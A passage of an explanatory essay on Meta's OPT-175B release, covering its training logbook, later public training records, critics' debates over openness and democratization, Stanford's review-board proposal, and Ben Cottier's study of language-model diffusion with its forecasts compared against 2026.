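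Publishing during a run is more open in one respect, because BigScience had no chance to leave out an embarrassing failure after seeing how the run ended. Meta waited until it had a working model. However, its logbook is a single continuous document, so it is easier to follow than hourly output spread over several sites.

A Hacker News reader pointed to an earlier example from outside language modelling. OpenAI's paper on OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, includes a log of ten months of changes to the model during training. But Meta was apparently the first large company to publish its engineers' daily notes on a finished language model of GPT-3's size.

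### Public training records since 2022

A few other developers followed in publishing training logbooks. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists the public ones known to Stas Bekman, who made more than half of the changes to BigScience's repository. By February 2024 the list had six entries, including two from BigScience and one from Meta. The others were a log for GLM-130B in English and Mandarin, Hugging Face's chronicles of IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter model that handles images as well as text, and a section of the paper on BloombergGPT, a model for finance. Bekman asked readers to tell him about any he had missed, so there may have been more.

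In 2025 the fullest records came from groups whose purpose was openness. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, goes further than Meta did by describing each experiment in a public GitHub issue before running it, then posting the results there. This makes it harder to invent a reason for a decision afterwards, and the experiments include separate tests of the kind that OPT-175B's engineers lacked the resources to run. Hugging Face instead wrote a long retrospective guide for its 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3. Its engineers had to restart training after a trillion tokens because of a bug in tensor parallelism, the same part of the software that had caused problems for Meta's team.

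Public laboratories also share what they learn. In *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026), the team behind AuroraGPT at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States warns that "At scale, failure is the default" and describes recovery at three levels: the whole job, a single machine and a single process. *Pretraining LLMs* (Foreman, 2026), a training course, sets aside about 30 minutes for starting a run and about 60 for keeping it going. Talks like these are more convenient for an engineer than 114 pages of notes, but the presenters have already decided what the lessons were, and a reader has much less material to base a disagreement on.

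## How openness advocates and safety researchers judged the release

Most published reactions to OPT-175B date from May 2022, when hardly anyone outside Meta had used it, so commentators were judging Meta's plan for sharing the model. Their reactions were mostly favourable. An MIT Technology Review article, which Martin reposted as *Meta has built a massive new language AI*, quotes Emily Bender, a computational linguist and frequent critic of language models, as applauding the transparency. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company behind BigScience, called it "a great move". Some critics wanted more openness, while others worried about its consequences.

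### How open it was

Connor Leahy had helped found both EleutherAI, which gives its models away, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. In IEEE Spectrum's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*, he welcomed the logbook and expected OPT-175B to help with some of EleutherAI's research. But he said that a model available only on request, under a noncommercial licence, "falls short of truly open".

He was right by the standards of EleutherAI, which had let anyone download its 20-billion-parameter model and the data used to train it. Others were comparing Meta with OpenAI, which offered access through an API, or with Google, which had published only a paper about its largest model. With those comparisons, *GPT-Free* could describe the same release as "nearly unfettered access". A developer can avoid this argument by listing each item it releases and the terms, because "open" means little unless people know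 what the release is being compared with.

Sameer Singh, who works on language models at the University of California, Irvine, told IEEE Spectrum that the training notes might be more useful to researchers than the model. His guess has held up fairly well, since researchers soon had BLOOM as an alternative to OPT-175B, and public training logbooks remained rare.

Singh also doubted Meta's stated reason for banning commercial use, which was that the technology was not ready for commercial deployment. He suspected that such restrictions had "less to do with potential damage than claimed", and that companies might need them to justify building and releasing a model at all. Both explanations could be true. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research laboratories, acknowledged a lot of interest inside the company in using OPT-175B commercially, and the licence restricted only outsiders. Singh wanted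 companies to allow commercial use of at least their smaller models, because practical use reveals limitations that laboratory tests miss.

Meta also stood to gain from the research. The Next Web's *Meta’s free GPT-3 replica exposes the business benefits of AI transparency* points out that outside experts would look for flaws and fixes without Meta paying them. The same is true of most open-source software, and the public can also benefit from this work.

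### Whether it democratized anything

Maarten Sap complained that few laboratories had the hardware to run OPT-175B. Ben Dickson wrote in The Next Web's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* that the 16 chips Meta AI called sufficient were equivalent to an Nvidia machine costing about $400,000.

Dickson argued more broadly that access to one model does not change who can build the next. Training costs millions of dollars and requires staff who can handle constant failures, as the logbook shows. He expected the cost to rise as models grew. Small companies would then rent models through APIs, and more laboratories would need partnerships with large firms, which would influence what the laboratories studied.

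He estimated that OPT-175B would still cost several million dollars to train, based on a figure of up to $27.6 million for GPT-3 and Meta's claim to have cut the carbon footprint to a seventh of GPT-3's. This method is unreliable because part of the carbon reduction came from cleaner electricity. His estimate is about right, though, since the run cost about $3.4 million at the hourly rate in the logbook.

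Pineau argued that outsiders could benefit from a model without training one. They could build a chatbot or a translation system on top of OPT-175B with "a relatively modest compute budget", or examine the model to find its faults. She said this scrutiny should come from "community researchers, not inside closed research labs".

This answers Dickson well, because a university group that could never train such a model might still discover something important about it. It answers Sap less well, because community researchers can scrutinise a model only if they can run it. The smaller OPT models help, but a fault in the largest may not appear in them.

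The hardware problem has since become worse for the largest models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That is 16 times as many as OPT-175B, so researchers who are free to download the weights may not have a machine that can hold them.

### Who should decide

On 17 May 2022, two weeks after Meta's announcement, Liang, Bommasani and two other Stanford academics objected in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* to each developer setting its own release policy. They argued that one careless developer could harm everyone, and that developers working separately would each have to discover the same dangers. They did not say that Meta had released too much or too little.

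They divided a release decision into four questions:

| Question | The Stanford group's approach | What Meta did with OPT |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Choose among many assets, from a paper or hosted access to weights, code, data and computing power | Released weights, code, a paper and the logbook, but not the dataset |
| To whom? | Widen access from trusted colleagues to approved applicants, then to the public | Gave OPT-175B to approved applicants and the smaller models to anyone |
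| When? | Move to the next stage only after time for analysis and a safety check | Made the smaller models public by late June without publishing harm tests of them |
| How? | Maintain the release, with fault reports from users and updates from the developer | Gave contact addresses but did not require licence holders to report anything |

Under the first question, they described an option that would have addressed the objections of several of Meta's critics. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers work with them there. The researchers get the computing power that Sap said they lacked, and the developer can still monitor use and withdraw access. But the researchers then depend on the company they may want to criticise.

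The group's main proposal was a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. It would work like this:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goal, the access required and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review the proposal and may question the researcher.
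4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it releases the assets to the researcher.

A developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know that it had. Liang and colleagues hoped norms would emerge from a series of such cases, since people find it easier to weigh one project's risks than to agree on a general policy.

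The risk plan is the important addition to Meta's procedure. But with three reviewers per request, the board would have had to complete 13,500 reviews to handle the 4,500 requests that Meta AI received in twelve weeks. Longer applications would have put some people off, but probably not enough to make the workload manageable.

The board was also voluntary, so even with more reviewers it could not have restrained careless developers, who were one of the main reasons for proposing it. It might still have helped well-meaning companies make better decisions, and it would have given outsiders a place to object.

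The Stanford group ended by discussing the democratization of AI, which Meta had invoked in its title. People often take this to mean that everyone should have access, the group wrote, but democracy is also a way of making decisions together under fair procedures. By that definition, OPT-175B was not democratized. Meta AI had said it hoped the release would help the community "collectively design responsible release strategies", but it had already chosen the strategy for this model. The Stanford group thanked Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, for comments, so the disagreement was at least friendly.

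The proposal does not seem to have produced a working board. When Meta offered LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, it again decided on applications itself. Later that year Stanford and Princeton held a workshop on open models, and Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023) describes sessions on principles, practices and policy without mentioning a review board. By then European negotiators were considering exemptions for open models in the AI Act, and members of the US Congress had asked Meta to explain why it had released LLaMA's weights.

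### Whether it sped up risky development

Safety researchers seem to have published few direct objections to OPT-175B in 2022. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to one in his newsletter, Import AI (2022). He called access to the weights "a big deal" because it allows analysis that an API does not, but added that it made proliferation more likely, since somebody could upload the weights to a file-sharing site. This happened to LLaMA the following year. The lack of alarm is understandable because OPT-175B could do little that GPT-3 had not done two years earlier.

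The most thorough safety-focused study is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier. He spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and consulted about 30 experts. He was concerned about diffusion, the spread of models, code and know-how from one developer to others, because it can bring very powerful AI sooner and increase the number of developers racing to build it.

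Pineau agreed with the first half of this. At the 2023 workshop she defended openness on the ground that it accelerates progress. She and Cottier differed about whether faster progress is a good thing, and no study of OPT-175B could settle that. Cottier did try to estimate how large the effect was:

| Quantity | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of GPT-3's final training run | $12 million | $5–33 million |
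| Computing cost of OPT-175B's final training run | $1.7 million | $1.5–2.3 million |
| All computing for OPT-175B, including experiments | $6 million | $4–10 million |
| Share of the computing needed to replicate GPT-3 that its published hyperparameters save | 8% | 1–20% |
| Time Meta would have saved if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Progress on practical language tasks gained from OPT-175B and BLOOM together | 0.5 months | 0–2 months |

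Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. Without published values, a developer has to run more trials to find good ones.

The $6 million figure agrees well with the logbook. Meta had its cluster for about three months, and 90 days at $2,500 an hour comes to $5.4 million. The $1.7 million figure for the final run looks low, and its range too narrow, because it is based on about 33 days of training when the run took 56.

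The other figures are judgements, not measurements, and the 8% shows how Cottier made them. His own intuition was that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of a project's computing. An expert suggested about 10%. Cottier gave the expert three times as much weight as himself:

(3 × 10% + 35%) ÷ 4 ≈ 16%

Cottier then halved the result, because developers could have borrowed settings from other published models if OpenAI had kept GPT-3's secret. The result also depends on the weights he chose. In one part of the study, he estimates that EleutherAI saved two weeks by copying GPT-3's settings, but in the summary he gives a month. He acknowledges that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

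His central finding, which depends less on the exact numbers, was that details of method had spread capability more than late releases of weights had. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build something like GPT-3, but they did not know it would be worth the money until OpenAI published its paper. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of that paper. Meta released OPT-175B 23 months after it, when the leading developers had little to learn from the weights.

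Cottier thought that OPT-175B and BLOOM would at least double the amount of relevant research, but he expected only half a month's progress from this, partly because APIs already served many researchers well enough. He also estimated that running BLOOM for a day would produce 150 million words for $240, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. But setting this up would take a very good computer science graduate about three months, so the saving would attract an organised propaganda operation more than a lone amateur.

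If details of method matter most, a logbook from the leading developer would be more dangerous to publish than its model. Meta's logbook posed less risk because it described how to reproduce a two-year-old result, and the developers best able to exploit it had already solved most of the same problems. It was more useful to groups further behind.

EleutherAI, one of those groups, may not have wanted to catch up. Cottier treated its 20-billion-parameter model as an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3, and saw a shortage of computing power as the main obstacle for developers in general. According to a comment on his study, some people at EleutherAI stopped at that size partly to avoid racing. It is unclear from one comment how much this influenced the decision, but it makes EleutherAI weaker evidence that a shortage of computing power alone held developers back.

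### Cottier's forecasts and the position in 2026

Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed on average. He was also 70% confident that, for at least five years, some developer willing to share its models would stay no more than a year behind the best results. He thought open releases would more likely than not decline after that, either because the leaders were too far ahead or because the developers who shared models had decided it was too risky.

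Four years on, the forecast that open releases would continue has proved very accurate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

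These gaps are far shorter than the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, a gap that would be even longer if those who doubt that OPT matched GPT-3 are right. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the distance from the true frontier could be greater. Cottier had named Meta as a developer that might keep up and keep sharing, a sensible guess in 2022, but Moonshot AI and Amazon now hold the positions he thought Meta might.

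The short gap also makes his central finding less applicable today. Late weights did little for the leading developers because of the delay. A competitor could learn much more from weights released three months behind the frontier, and a malicious user could get something close to the best available model. Moonshot AI evidently took the risk of misuse seriously, since Maier reports that it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that attack software flaws) before releasing the weights. Cottier had expected developers to stop publishing if they judged release too risky. Moonshot AI instead tried to make the model safer and published it, although people who have the weights may be able to train the ability back in.

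His forecast about closed leaders is harder to judge. OpenAI and Google still withhold the weights of their best models, but they also did in 2022, so what they disclose about their methods would be a better test. The clearest recent example of a company withholding information comes from Anthropic, which was not one of his three companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

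Meta risked little by publishing its engineers' notes, since they described a copy of a rival's old model, while Anthropic was protecting research at the frontier. Anthropic's reason is also close to Cottier's advice that leading developers should guard their insights. METR could share its main conclusions freely and provide a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the redactions make the assessment harder to check for everyone who relies on it. METR warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether it chose the right one.
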